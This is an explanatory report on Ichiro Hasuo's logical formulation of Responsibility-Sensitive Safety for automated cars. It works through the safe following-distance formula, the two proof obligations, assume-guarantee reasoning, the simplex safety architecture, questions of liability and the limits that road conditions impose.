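# Ichiro Hasuo's logical account of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for automated driving

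## What Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is and how Hasuo restates it

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a method for proving mathematically that an automated car will not cause a collision if it follows certain rules. The method comes from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, where Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, worked out how much room a car must keep and what it must do when it has less than that. The logician and computer scientist Ichiro Hasuo (2022) restated the method as a logical framework in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*. He keeps Mobileye's mathematics for the simplest case almost unchanged and adds an account of what a safety rule is, what one must prove about it, and what each driver may assume about the others.

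### How much evidence is enough

Developers usually argue that an automated car is safe by reporting its crashes per million miles or the share of simulated test scenarios it passed. Neither figure settles how much testing is enough. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate how much driving would be needed. They start from the roughly one-in-a-million chance that a human driver in the United States has a fatal accident in an hour of driving, and suppose that society will want machines to be a thousand times better. Showing this would take a billion hours of driving, or thirty billion miles at an average of 30 miles per hour. A thousand test cars running day and night at that speed would take about 114 years. Testing would have to start again after any change to the planning software, since nobody can know whether the new code introduced a fault.

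The authors chose the thousandfold target themselves, inspired by air bags and aviation standards, and a lower target would require fewer miles. By the same arithmetic, showing that a system matches human drivers would take thirty million miles, which those thousand cars would cover in six weeks. Even then, a test without deaths would be weak evidence of safety. A system that kills someone once in a million hours on average has roughly a 37 per cent chance of killing nobody in a million-hour test, in which case its record would be the same as that of a system that never kills.

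Simulation makes it easier to test a car over many miles, but someone has to validate the simulator. A simulator that perfectly predicts the accident rate of one driving program can still fail on a revised version. The revised program may, very rarely, do something odd that confuses human drivers, and the simulator will miss the resulting crashes if its simulated humans never get confused in that way. Lists of test scenarios have a related weakness, because a developer can tune a car to the list. In *Proving Safety of Automated Driving Vehicles*, Hasuo (2023) asks how extensive such a list must be and calls setting a standard "nontrivial". The National Institute of Informatics' *A New Method for Mathematically Proving the Safety of Automated Driving Vehicles* (2022), a press release about related work by Hasuo's team, also questions whether statistics can explain a car's safety in a way that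 society finds convincing.

A mathematical proof would avoid the question of sample size, and its steps would serve as an explanation anyone could follow. But a proof needs an exact definition of everything it mentions. Haydon, Bondu and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving*, attribute the difficulty to the complexity of the vehicles and of their interaction. A modern car's controller mixes numerical optimisation with machine learning, and its maker may be the only one who can inspect it. Proving anything about traffic directly would require an exact model of every car on the road.

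RSS avoids this by treating each vehicle as a black box and imposing a contract on its behaviour, as Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023) describe in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*. The claim that there will be no collision then has two parts. The first is that no collision occurs if all vehicles follow the rules, and the second is that all vehicles do follow them. Only the first needs a mathematical proof, which can ignore engines, sensors and neural networks. The second remains an unproved assumption. Haydon and colleagues think it is realistic, because the rules are simple enough to write into standards and a supervising component in the car can enforce them. They ask pedestrians to follow only very mild rules, such as not jumping onto highways, which law and custom already enforce.

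Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues based the contract's content on tort law, the branch of law that deals with harm to others. Its Duty of Care obliges people to take reasonable care in acts that could hurt somebody, and courts decide case by case what counts as reasonable. RSS is one mathematical interpretation of that duty. Its inventors wanted it to agree with how people understand the duty, and to prevent all accidents if everyone followed it. They also wanted it to allow agile driving. A rule that let a car change lanes only when no other driver would have to adjust might be considered careful, but in most societies it would block traffic. Finally, they wanted to be able to verify efficiently that a car follows the interpretation, which excludes any interpretation under which an innocent-looking move can make a car the cause of an accident much later.

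### Hasuo and the paper of June 2022

Hasuo is a professor at the National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo who specialises in verification. According to CONFEST 2026's *Ichiro Hasuo*, a conference biography, he received his doctorate from Radboud University Nijmegen in 2008 and later founded a start-up, Imiron. From October 2016 to March 2025 he directed a project on "metamathematics for systems design" under ERATO, a basic-research programme of the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST). The project aimed to bring formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving programs correct, into manufacturing, with automated driving as the main application. JST's *HASUO Metamathematics for Systems Design* describes a "top-down" use of logic, similar in spirit to RSS, that starts from the safety goal and breaks it into smaller assumptions that are easier to check and enforce.

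Hasuo posted his ten-page, single-author paper on 7 June 2022. RSS already had a following in industry and standards committees, but Hasuo judged its logical foundations largely unexplored. He thought its variety of uses had obscured its theoretical substance, as had presentations for lay audiences, including Mobileye's web page, that dwelt on its ideology. He wanted to write an introduction that different research communities could share, as groundwork for a logical theory, machine-checkable proofs and software tools. The specific contributions he names are two requirements on every safety rule and a description of how they fit together, so that each driver guarantees the behaviour the others rely on.

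### The safety rule

Hasuo defines a safety rule as a pair R = (C, P), where C is the safety condition and P is the proper response. Each rule is made for one driving scenario, such as a straight road with another car ahead, or a crossing.

The definition requires C to be a rigorous mathematical condition that mentions only present values of physical quantities, so that a car can check it at once. "Keep a sensible distance" is not rigorous, because two honest observers could disagree about whether a car had done so. "The car ahead will not brake hard in the next five seconds" is precise enough, but a car cannot check it at once because it concerns the future. P is a control strategy that keeps the car safe, typically until it comes to a halt. On a single lane, for example, C compares the present gap to the car ahead with a minimum distance that depends on both cars' present speeds, and P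 is to brake at a comfortable rate after a short delay. In the slides of his 2023 talk, Hasuo explains the condition to lay readers as "You can still escape", where the proper response, P, is the means of escape.

The model for this arrangement is the precondition, an idea from the theory of computer programs. A precondition is a statement that must be true just before a piece of code runs for the code to do its job. Take a program that repeatedly subtracts 1 from a number x and stops when x is exactly 0. If x starts at 3, the program passes through 2 and 1 and stops at 0, but if x starts at 2.5, it skips from 0.5 to −0.5 and goes on forever. The precondition is that x is a whole number and not negative. A single proof covers every such x, so anyone who checks the precondition at the start knows, without watching the program run, that it will stop.

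C plays the same role for P. Someone proves in advance that starting P in any state where C is true leads to no collision. A car on the road then does not need to predict the future in detail. It measures positions and speeds and checks whether C is true. If it is, the car can avoid a collision by starting P at that moment. The countdown program's guarantee covered only its end, but this one must cover every instant of the manoeuvre, because the cars could collide before they stop. The proof gives no assurance about braking that starts after C has become false.

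Most of this appears in the 2017 paper under other names. Hasuo defined his own terms because the names for the core concepts varied from paper to paper.

| Hasuo's term | Mobileye's term in 2017 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rule | no explicit name | The pair of a safety condition and a proper response |
| Safety condition | Safe distance | A condition, checkable at once, from which safety follows |
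| Proper response | Proper response | The control strategy that keeps the car safe |
| Responsibility principle | Safety rule, or common sense rule | An informal principle about how road users behave |

Readers of both papers can misread "safety rule", which can mean an informal maxim for Mobileye but always means the mathematical pair for Hasuo. "Safe distance" was also a narrow name, since a condition for another scenario need not involve distance. Haydon and colleagues write the pair as (A, α), while Eberhart and colleagues write it as (P, α), where P is now the condition.

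"Proper response" is the one term Hasuo kept, but its meaning has shifted a little too. For Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, the proper response on a single lane applies to both cars. The rear car must brake after its response time, and the front car must not brake harder than a fixed maximum. Hasuo's proper response is a strategy only for the subject vehicle, the car under our control. The limit on the other car's braking becomes an assumption of the proof. Separating what a car does from what it may assume is perhaps the main gain of the restatement.

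### What a driver may assume of others

Unlike the countdown program, a car does not run alone. On a busy highway it may have other vehicles in front, behind and on both sides, and if they all close in, it will be hit whatever its controller does. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this example to reject what they call absolute safety, the property of an action after which no accident can ever follow. No action of the surrounded car has that property. A designer cannot forbid the situation either, because it arises on every highway with more than two lanes, and a car could avoid it only by "staying in the parking lot".

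Hasuo takes the example to show that no condition C on present positions and speeds, however cautious, can guarantee a safe future if the other cars may do anything. Every safety proof therefore needs premises about other road users, and these are hard to choose. Driving becomes impossible if a driver must allow for the worst that others could physically do, but premises that assume too much good behavior will often be false, and then the proof will not apply.

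RSS aims for limits that a reasonable driver would accept. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian standing in a residential street. They assume that the pedestrian may speed up for half a second, at no more than 2 metres per second squared, and then slow down at the same rate. The pedestrian covers up to 25 centimetres in each phase, so an approaching car must be able to stay outside a circle with a radius of 50 centimetres around the pedestrian's starting position. If the pedestrian bolts across the road, the assumption fails and the calculation guarantees nothing.

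Hasuo describes such limits as contracts that every road user must respect and may assume the others respect too. They come from five responsibility principles, which he takes from Mobileye and likens to the duties people commonly expect of human drivers.

1. "Don't hit the car in front of you." This forbids following so closely that sudden braking ahead ends in a crash. Mobileye compares it with the two-second rule for human drivers. It has limits: if the front car rolls backwards down a hill into the car behind, common sense blames the front car.

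2. "Don't cut in recklessly." A driver must not move sideways into another car's path without enough room. Cars that travel side by side are already too close lengthwise, so there the sideways gap decides. In the 2017 definitions a situation on a multi-lane road counts as dangerous only when two cars are too close in both directions.

3. "Right of way is given, not taken." This forbids insisting on priority at the cost of a crash. Suppose a car is stuck in a junction although its own light is red. A driver who approaches on green, with enough distance to stop, has to brake. The same holds for a pedestrian who steps onto a crossing against the light while the car can still stop in time.

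4. "Be cautious in areas with limited visibility." A driver must not treat hidden space as empty, whether a parked car might conceal a child or a building blocks the view into a side road. "But I couldn't see him" is a poor defence for someone who ought to have slowed down. The opposite extreme is no use either, since a car that expected a vehicle at the worst possible speed behind every obstacle would drive far too timidly. This principle too depends on reasonable assumptions, here about what may be out of sight.

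5. "If you can avoid a crash without causing another one, you must." This forbids letting a collision happen merely because somebody else is at fault. If an object suddenly appears in the road, Mobileye expects the car to swerve into the next lane, even against the rules on lane markings, provided that it hits nothing there. The formal version of 2017 lets the car plan its escape on the supposition that the offending driver carries on as before, but the manoeuvre must still respect what the car owes to everyone else.

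Words such as "recklessly" and "cautious" have no mathematical meaning. To give them one, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote a long series of general definitions for lanes, junctions, unstructured roads and pedestrians. Hasuo leaves the principles informal, and whoever writes a proof translates them into exact conditions for the one scenario it covers. Each translation can be short enough for an outsider to inspect, but a very large number of scenarios need one.

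## The two proof obligations, worked out for a safe following distance

Anyone who proposes a safety rule (C, P) in Hasuo's framework must prove two things. The safety requirement is that starting P at any moment when C is true leads to no collision. The responsibility requirement is that every execution of P that starts in a state where C is true respects the five responsibility principles. Both requirements cover all executions because P usually leaves something open, such as what the car does just before it brakes. The safety requirement also covers the first instant, so the rule would fail it if C could be true while two cars were already touching.

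The safety proof assumes that other vehicles follow the principles, which limit, for example, how closely another car may pull in. The responsibility proof shows that the subject vehicle follows them too. Our car's safety therefore depends on others behaving responsibly, and the second proof entitles them to rely on our car doing the same. Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each component is proved to behave well on the assumption that the others do.

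The safety requirement alone could allow a reckless cut-in. For example, a response might avoid the car ahead by swerving into the next lane, on the assumption that drivers there will brake, as the fifth principle obliges them to do if they can. That response might well cause no collisions, but the responsibility requirement rules it out.

### The distance formula

Hasuo's worked example is the single-lane case from the 2017 paper, where the subject vehicle follows another car and responds by braking at the hardest comfortable rate after a response time of at most ρ. The safety condition is

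x_f − x_r > max( 0, v_r ρ + ½ a_max ρ² + (v_r + a_max ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max) )

Hasuo's group adopted the short forms b_min and b_max in later papers. Hasuo quotes the sample values from a 2020 calibration study by Xu, Wang and Wu.

| Symbol | Meaning | Sample value |
|---|---|---|
| x_f, x_r | Positions of the front and rear car along the lane | measured on the road |
| v_f, v_r | Speeds of the front and rear car | measured on the road |
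| ρ | Longest time before the rear car starts to brake | 0.3 s |
| a_max | Hardest acceleration of the rear car during that time | 2 m/s² |
| b_min | Hardest comfortable braking of the rear car | 4 m/s² |
| b_max | Hardest emergency braking of the front car | 8 m/s² |

The value b_min is the hardest braking that passengers find comfortable. The label "min" makes sense because the rear car must brake at least this hard, and braking harder only leaves more room. Hasuo ignores the lengths of the cars. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues measure from the front of the rear car to the back of the front car, and the numbers below should be read the same way.

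Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. During the response time, the rear car covers 6 metres at its present speed and another 9 centimetres by accelerating to 20.6 m/s. It then needs 53.0 metres to stop. The front car needs only 25 metres, which the formula subtracts because the rear car can use that stretch of road too. The safe distance is about 34.1 metres, or 1.7 seconds at 20 m/s, slightly less than the two-second rule for human drivers requires. The same calculation gives 10.9 metres when both cars drive at 10 m/s and 69.9 metres at 30 m/s.

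Most of the 34.1 metres is needed because the rear car brakes gently for comfort. If it were prepared to brake at 7.9 m/s², almost as hard as the front car, about 8 metres would be enough. With a slower reaction of ρ = 1 s and both cars again at 20 m/s, the distance rises to 56.5 metres, because the rear car travels further before it brakes and may by then have reached 22 m/s.

If the front car is stationary, its braking distance is zero and the rear car needs the full 59.1 metres. It would need the same distance behind a moving car that could stop instantly. Hasuo excludes that possibility and assumes that the front car does nothing worse than emergency braking at b_max. His example of an excluded case is a comet that hits the front car and stops it suddenly, which he compares to the legal notion of an act of God. No responsibility principle covers this exclusion, so it is an extra premise.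 He defends it in the same way as the others, on the grounds that the rear car is not responsible for a crash caused by a comet, just as it is not responsible for one caused by somebody else's reckless cut-in.

The "no comet" premise also excludes more ordinary events, such as the front car hitting a fallen tree and stopping far more sharply than any brakes could stop it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that a rule cannot allow for every such event, because letting b_max grow without limit amounts to treating every car ahead as if it stood still. This would add 25 metres to every gap at 72 km/h, and traffic could not flow normally. They want regulation to set the values, but that leaves open whether any fixed braking rate suits a real car on a real road.

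### Why the formula is enough

An execution of the proper response can vary in what the rear car does during the response time ρ and in what the front car does throughout. In the worst case, which Hasuo calls obvious, the rear car accelerates at a_max for the whole of ρ and the front car brakes at b_max from the start. The rear car is then as far forward as it can be at every moment, and the front car as far back, so if they do not collide in this case, they cannot collide under any other permitted behaviour.

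This leaves a single definite motion, and the proof requires finding when the gap is smallest. The gap shrinks while the rear car is faster and grows while the front car is faster. As long as the front car is moving, the rear car's speed relative to it steadily increases. At first the rear car speeds up while the front car slows down. Then both brake, but the front car loses speed more quickly. Once the front car has stopped, the rear car cannot be slower. So the rear car may change from being slower to being faster, but never back again.

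Hasuo distinguishes four patterns. With the sample values and a rear car that starts at 20 m/s, the front car's starting speed decides which one occurs:

| Front car's starting speed | Which car is faster | When the gap is smallest |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 m/s | The rear car, until it halts | When the rear car halts |
| 20 to 23 m/s | The front car at first; the rear car from some point in the response time | At the start or at the halt |
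| 23 to 43.6 m/s | The front car at first; the rear car from some point in its braking | At the start or at the halt |
| Above 43.6 m/s | The front car, until the rear car halts | At the start |

Suppose a front car travelling at 30 m/s starts 3 metres ahead of the rear car. The gap grows for about two seconds, to 11.7 metres, and then shrinks to roughly 10 centimetres by the time the rear car stops. The formula gives a minimum starting gap of 2.9 metres here, so 3 metres was just enough.

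The proof therefore has to check only two moments, the start and the rear car's halt. At the start, the front car must be ahead, so x_f − x_r must be greater than 0. The rear car travels v_r ρ + ½ a_max ρ² while responding and (v_r + a_max ρ)² / (2 b_min) while braking to a halt. In every pattern where the halt matters, the front car has already stopped by then, after travelling v_f² / (2 b_max). The rear car stops behind the front car exactly when the starting gap exceeds the rear car's total distance minus the front car's. The formula combines the two conditions by taking the maximum of this difference and 0. When the front car is so fast that the difference is negative, the maximum is 0 and any positive gap is enough.

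### Why comfortable braking must be the weaker

The proof fails if the rear car can become the slower one again, so Hasuo assumes that b_min is smaller than b_max. He calls this assumption crucial. In the 2017 paper, it appears only inside the proof.

An example invented for this report shows what happens without it. Let ρ be 0. The rear car drives at 20 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², while the front car drives at 10 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s². Both stop after 25 metres, so the formula requires only a positive gap. But the rear car is much faster at first. After 1.67 seconds, when both are moving at 6.7 m/s, it has covered 22.2 metres and the front car 13.9, so the gap has shrunk by 8.3 metres before widening again. If the cars had started 5 metres apart, they would have collided after 0.6 seconds, with the rear car still 6.3 m/s faster. If the collision is ignored, the calculated positions put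 the rear car ahead of the front car for a time and then behind it again.

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) found this problem while modelling the formula for real vehicles in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*. Their remedy applies when the rear car brakes harder and is still faster at the end of the response time. They calculate how far the gap shrinks before the two speeds are equal, and require the larger of that distance and the distance given by the original formula. For the invented example, their equations give 8.33 metres.

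This doesn't contradict the theorem, whose assumption excludes the case, but it does restrict how a designer may choose the parameters. A designer who knows that the vehicle ahead is a heavy lorry with weak brakes might lower b_max to follow more closely. If b_max then falls below b_min, the formula can give too short a distance. Leaving b_max high is safe, since the proof covers every front vehicle that brakes less hard than b_max. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, also assume the weaker braking rate for the rear car in their machine-checked proof of the formula.

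### The responsibility proof

Hasuo's second proof is two sentences long. Principles 1 and 5, which forbid hitting the car in front and require avoiding a crash where possible, hold because the safety theorem rules out a collision. Principles 2 to 4 do not apply because this scenario has no cutting in, right of way or hidden areas. He calls the argument informal because the principles are informal, but he thinks such arguments have great practical value for explaining a car's behaviour to the public and deciding who is liable.

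The argument leaves out any car behind the subject vehicle. In a queue of traffic, the subject vehicle is also the front car for the vehicle behind it, whose safety proof assumes that the front car will not brake harder than b_max. No principle states that duty, so the responsibility proof does not establish it, although the 2017 definitions do impose it on the front car. *Vision Zero* (2019), which generalises the rule to other ways of braking, expresses both cars' duties as limits on speed. The rear car must go no faster than its assumed braking manoeuvre allows, and the front car must go no slower than its own assumed manoeuvre allows.

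Hasuo's rule already nearly fulfils this duty. When the subject vehicle brakes for the car ahead, it brakes at b_min, which is less than b_max, the hardest braking that the car behind assumes. Only the response time needs an additional limit, because Hasuo lets the car behave arbitrarily during it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose their definitions so that duties towards different cars would not conflict. If a front car had to speed up whenever another car approached quickly from behind, a car in the middle of a queue might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

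### Whether the mutual assumptions are circular

The two proofs may seem circular. Our car respects the first principle because the safety theorem applies to it. The theorem applies because the car ahead behaves responsibly, and that car's responsible behaviour may depend on the next car's. This chain ends with the leading car on an open road, but returns to our car on a ring road.

The 2017 paper avoids the problem by wording its duties as limits on a car's own acceleration. A driver can respect such a limit whatever anybody else does, but no driver alone can guarantee the outcome required by a duty like "Don't hit the car in front of you". Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that there will be no collisions if all cars on a multi-lane road respect these limits at all times. Their proof considers two cars at a time and uses induction along the journey. Before a crash the distance must first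 become unsafe, and from that moment the proper responses keep the cars apart until the distance is safe again or the cars are no longer approaching each other.

Mutual reliance on outcomes can still be sound. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) shows when it is, using two small programs that share the variables c and d, both initially 0. One program repeatedly copies d into c, and the other repeatedly copies c into d. The first guarantees that c stays 0 as long as d does, and the second guarantees the reverse. These guarantees alone prove that both variables stay 0, because the first program to change its variable would violate its guarantee while the other program's guarantee still held.

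Now suppose the guarantees are that c and d will eventually equal 1. Each program still meets its guarantee if the other does, yet both variables remain 0 forever. The argument fails because neither program violates its guarantee at any particular moment. Similarly, two drivers at a junction who each wait for the other to go first will not collide, but they will never get through. The argument works for a guarantee not to crash, because a crash happens at a definite moment.

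The order of events therefore has to enter the statement of the guarantee. "If the others behave throughout the journey, so will I" is too weak, because an offence by somebody else at one o'clock would excuse a crash at noon. Eberhart and colleagues use a five-part statement instead, the Hoare quintuple, written A : [P] α [Q] : G. It extends a three-part form that the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare introduced in 1969 for ordinary programs. For a car braking behind another one, the parts are as follows:

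| Part | Role | In the car-following case |
|---|---|---|
| A | Assumption about the surroundings | The front car's acceleration stays within set limits and it does not reverse |
| P | Precondition at the start | The gap exceeds the formula's distance |
| α | Program | Brake until the car has stopped |
| Q | Postcondition at the end | The car is stationary |
| G | Guarantee throughout | The rear car is behind the front car |

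The definition requires that, at every moment of the execution, if A has held from the start up to and including that moment, then so has G. Suppose the front car first exceeds its limits three seconds into the manoeuvre. The quintuple still guarantees no collision before then, but nothing from then on. Later misconduct by others therefore no longer excuses an earlier crash. The group's previous logic put A and G into a single safety condition, which did not separate what the car relies on from what it must guarantee.

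This removes most of the circularity, but one case remains. If two cars rely on each other and both fail at the same instant, each one's assumption has failed by that instant, so both quintuples remain true. The usual remedy is to make the guarantee hold slightly longer than the assumption. Jonsson and Tsay's *Assumption/Guarantee Specifications in Linear-Time Temporal Logic*, which credits the idea to Misra and Chandy, requires the guarantee to hold up to the present step whenever the assumption has held up to the previous one. Each car then meets its guarantee at the first step and, by induction, at every later step. The quintuple's definition doesn't require this, because it lets a breach of the assumption at the present instant excuse a breach of the guarantee at the same instant.

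In the car-following case, the extra step follows from physics. The safety condition requires a gap strictly larger than the worst case uses up, so some road always remains between the cars while A holds. If the front car brakes too hard, that gap takes time to close, so any crash comes after A is broken. If every controller on the ring road respects the braking limit and no outside object, such as a comet, hits a car, then a car can stop too sharply only by hitting the one ahead. That car must itself have stopped too sharply at an earlier time, and so on round the ring. Every crash would therefore require an earlier crash, which rules out a first crash and hence any crash at all.

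Eberhart and colleagues prove quintuples for one subject vehicle and treat the others as its surroundings, rather than composing the guarantees of several vehicles in this way. In their main case study, the subject vehicle changes lanes to pull over on the shoulder while other cars may change speed. Here they assume that every car behind keeps its own RSS distance, and remark that the subject vehicle would not be responsible for a collision from behind anyway.

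## What the proofs say about a real car

A safety rule covers one manoeuvre in one scenario, but a journey contains many scenarios, with ordinary driving in between. To get from single rules to a whole drive, Hasuo takes a list of rules, each with a condition Cᵢ and a response Pᵢ. He calls a car's trajectory compliant if at every moment at least one of the following is true:

- some safety condition Cᵢ holds;
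- the car is carrying out some proper response Pᵢ, which it began when Cᵢ held.

Hasuo proves that a compliant trajectory contains no collision if every rule on the list meets the safety requirement. He considers an arbitrary moment in the trajectory. If a rule's condition holds at that moment, the cars are not touching, because the safety requirement rules out a collision at the instant a response would start. If a response is under way, it began when its condition was true, so the safety requirement rules out a collision for as long as the response runs.

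Whether a car complies depends on when it began its response. With the sample values used earlier, a car at 20 m/s needs a gap of 34.1 metres behind another car at the same speed. Suppose the gap is 36 metres when the front car brakes hard. The safe-distance condition soon becomes false and stays false for most of the braking, but the rear car still complies if it started its response in time. A car that follows at 20 metres does not comply, however hard it brakes.

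### A compliant car at a junction

Suppose the list contains only the following-distance rule. A car stays 40 metres behind the one ahead, enters a junction, and is hit by a van from a side road. The condition was true all along, so the car complied as the definition is written and still crashed. The crash doesn't refute the theorem, because Hasuo proved the rule for a single lane with two cars. At a junction the rule fails the safety requirement, because braking may leave the car in the van's path. Each condition therefore has to include a clause that the car is in the scenario the rule's proof covers, which the definition of compliance leaves unstated.

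The definition also requires only that at least one condition be true at any moment. That is enough only if each rule accounts for every vehicle that matters at that moment. A car with one vehicle ahead and another merging from the side needs a rule proved for both together, since braking for one may put it in the way of the other. The list of rules must therefore cover combinations of hazards as well as single ones.

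Something similar to the junction case has happened in simulation. In *Automatic Generation of Test-cases of Increasing Complexity for Autonomous Vehicles at Intersections* (2022), Karimi and Duggirala tested the autopilot of CARLA, a driving simulator, at a four-way stop, a T-intersection and an uncontrolled Y-intersection, adding cars to make the tests harder. Using an RSS software library raised the autopilot's success rate but did not guarantee that it passed. Haydon and colleagues cite this report as showing that the autopilot behaved dangerously at an intersection even with the library in use. They explain that the library's rule was essentially the following-distance one.

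The experiment is a limited test of RSS itself, because the autopilot could fail by breaking a right-of-way rule as well as by colliding, and the theorem excludes only collisions. The other cars also followed scripted paths, so they would not brake for a car already in the intersection, although the RSS principles would require it. The experiment still shows that a car can be dangerous even after its developer installs a proved rule.

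### Guarding a controller nobody can verify

Hasuo sees two obstacles to proving that a real car always complies with the rules. Its controller is too complex to verify easily, and the rules have to cover a huge number of scenarios, each of which needs its own proof.

His answer is the simplex architecture, a design from the 1990s in which a monitor hands control from a complex controller to a simple one when danger nears. The parts of a safety rule fit it neatly:

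| Part | What it does | What RSS supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced controller | Drives normally, aiming at comfort, progress and fuel economy as well as safety | Nothing; it remains a black box |
| Decision module | Watches the situation and chooses which controller drives | The safety conditions |
| Baseline controller | Takes over when the conditions are about to fail | The proper responses |

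If the baseline controller restores a safety condition, the decision module gives control back. With the sample values, the formula requires a gap of 13.5 centimetres even at standstill, because the car behind might accelerate for 0.3 seconds before braking again. If a car has stopped 10 centimetres behind a stationary one, the baseline controller therefore keeps it there until the one ahead moves off.

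The decision module has to switch in time, but a computer checks the road only at intervals. If both cars are at 20 m/s and the front one starts to brake at 8 m/s² while the rear one accelerates, the margin above the required distance shrinks by about 3.1 metres in a tenth of a second, so a module that checks ten times a second could find the condition already false. The proper response allows any behaviour within the acceleration limit for a response time of up to 0.3 seconds, so we can count it as having begun at the last check when the condition was true. The car then has about 0.2 seconds left to start braking.

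With this design nobody has to verify the advanced controller, because safety depends only on the decision module and the baseline controller. The design also makes an incomplete list of scenarios useful. The car is protected in the scenarios the list covers, and in others the advanced controller drives without that protection, as it would have done anyway. For this to work, the decision module must recognise which scenario the car is in, and the proofs of the individual rules don't establish that it can.

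Another reason Hasuo gives for writing rules one at a time is that a proved rule is irrevocable, so the collection can only grow. He calls the rules "common assets of humankind" that may serve for decades. The theorems are permanent if their proofs are correct, though he admits that human error is easy to imagine in proofs about complex scenarios. The numbers people put into the theorems are less permanent. For example, a limit on how hard the front car can brake may suit today's traffic but be wrong once better tyres are common.

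### Who is liable for a crash

Hasuo doesn't expect RSS to end accidents, since human drivers in particular may break the rules. He thinks it can still help to settle who is to blame. His argument runs as follows:

1. The five responsibility principles are duties that every road user owes the others.
2. If everyone keeps these duties, there is no collision.
3. When a collision happens, then, somebody broke a duty, and whoever did so is liable.
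4. A vehicle that kept its duties is therefore not responsible.

The second premise is a theorem only for situations where somebody has proved a rule correct, and even then it depends on the "no comet" premise. For example, if a fallen tree stops the front car dead, two cars may collide even though nobody broke a principle, and the argument cannot be used to hold anyone responsible.

The last step also doesn't follow from the third alone. Even if everyone who breaks a duty is liable, others may be too. Product-liability law, for example, can make a manufacturer pay for a defect without proof of carelessness. Courts may also look beyond road users, such as to a city that failed to salt an icy road. Whether breaking one of the five principles is the only ground for liability is a legal question, which we can't settle by proving a theorem about braking distances.

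The principles are also vague. A proof that leaves "recklessly" undefined doesn't help a judge decide whether someone cut in recklessly. Hasuo replies that the safety rules are exact even though the principles are not, and that keeping a rule is strong evidence of having acted responsibly. If a car's log records that it was 40 metres behind the car ahead at 20 m/s and began braking at 4 m/s² within 0.3 seconds, anyone can check those figures against the formula.

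This is a reasonable claim about evidence, and more modest than the four-step argument. The rule still depends on the informal responsibility proof for its link to the principles. A court could accept every number in the log and still question whether 8 m/s² was a sensible limit for the car ahead. It would also have reason to ask who chose the value, because manufacturers stand to gain from a clear boundary. Hasuo says their exposure to unexpected liability may be holding back automated driving.

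Researchers who assign responsibility for simulated crashes use RSS alongside other models. The method in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) keeps the provoking car's path fixed and replaces the system under test with a reference model. If the model avoids the crash, the tested system could have avoided it too. The main reference model follows a United Nations standard for automated lane keeping, and RSS is one of two auxiliary models. The main model brakes by degrees, which is closer to how drivers brake than a binary switch between safe and unsafe.

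### A safety score and an industry standard

Hasuo describes using the same inequality to score a drive. The score is the margin by which a trajectory satisfies the safety condition, so a negative score marks a violation. With both cars at 20 m/s, a gap of 40 metres scores about +5.9 and a gap of 30 metres about −4.1. The smallest distance during a drive is a cruder measure because it ignores speed. Time to collision, a common measure, divides the gap by the closing speed, so it is infinite for two cars at the same speed even when they are 2 metres apart. With both cars at 20 m/s, the RSS score for that gap is −32.1. Some versions of the score also depend on whether the car began a proper response when it needed one.

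Hasuo singles out IEEE 2846 as a standard where RSS has found advocates. The engineering association IEEE (2022) published it on 22 April of that year, about six weeks before his paper, and lists it as active. The standard sets out a minimum set of assumptions about how other road users may foreseeably behave, which developers must consider in whatever safety model they use, but it doesn't prescribe RSS. In Hasuo's terms, it standardises part of what a driver may assume of others and leaves the conditions and responses to the developer. According to the working group's page, IEEE's *WG*, the standard doesn't cover errors of perception and prediction, and it doesn't guarantee overall safety.

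IEEE (2026) reported in May that the group's amendment to the standard, which covers more scenarios and more kinds of road user, was available as an approved draft, with formal publication due in the summer. A companion guide from April 2025 explains how to apply the assumptions, including how to find values for them. The group's eight voting members in May included Waymo, Nvidia and Zoox, but not Mobileye.

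### Slopes, ice and worn brakes

The formula treats braking rates as fixed numbers, although a real car's braking depends on its tyres, its brakes and the road. Koopman and colleagues examined this problem in 2019, three years before Hasuo's paper. They wanted to improve Mobileye's formulation of RSS, and Intel, which then owned Mobileye, funded the work and employed one of them. Their objections also apply to Hasuo's account because he kept the formula and its fixed parameters.

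On a downhill road, gravity works against the brakes. In a bend, the tyres use part of their grip to turn the car, which leaves less for braking. Brakes fade when they overheat and weaken when wet. Two cars on the same stretch of road may also have different grip, as when the front car brakes on a cleared wheel track in the snow and the one behind is slightly to the side, on ice. The front car may also brake harder than expected. Koopman and colleagues note that most vehicles are not designed to brake harder than 1 g, or 9.8 m/s², but that some on public roads probably can. Hasuo's sample limit is 8 m/s². If the front car brakes at 9.8 m/s² instead, the required gap at 20 m/s rises from 34.1 to 38.7 metres.

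Koopman and colleagues treat b_min as the least braking the rear car is certain to achieve, whereas Hasuo sets it to a comfortable rate of 4 m/s², well below what the car can do on a dry road. The difference leaves braking in reserve. A 5 per cent descent reduces the car's deceleration by about 0.5 m/s², and the controller can make that up by braking harder. The reserve runs out when the friction coefficient falls to about 0.4, below which the car can't brake at 4 m/s². If ice limits the rear car to 1 m/s² while the front car still has good grip, the gap at 20 m/s has to be 193 metres.

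Koopman and colleagues give a similar example at a higher speed, with both cars travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and a response time of half a second. If the rear car is on ice and the front car is on a good surface, the safe distance is more than half a kilometre. Other drivers would not tolerate such gaps on a dry summer day, so a developer can't assume the worst case everywhere.

Conditions that change during the manoeuvre are harder still. In another of their examples, a car starts down a steep valley on dry pavement, meets ice halfway and slides to the bottom. The car ahead has already slid through the bottom and up the other side, and now slides back into the rear car. The rear car had left a large gap, and its safety condition held when it began to brake, but it could no longer carry out the response that had been proved safe.

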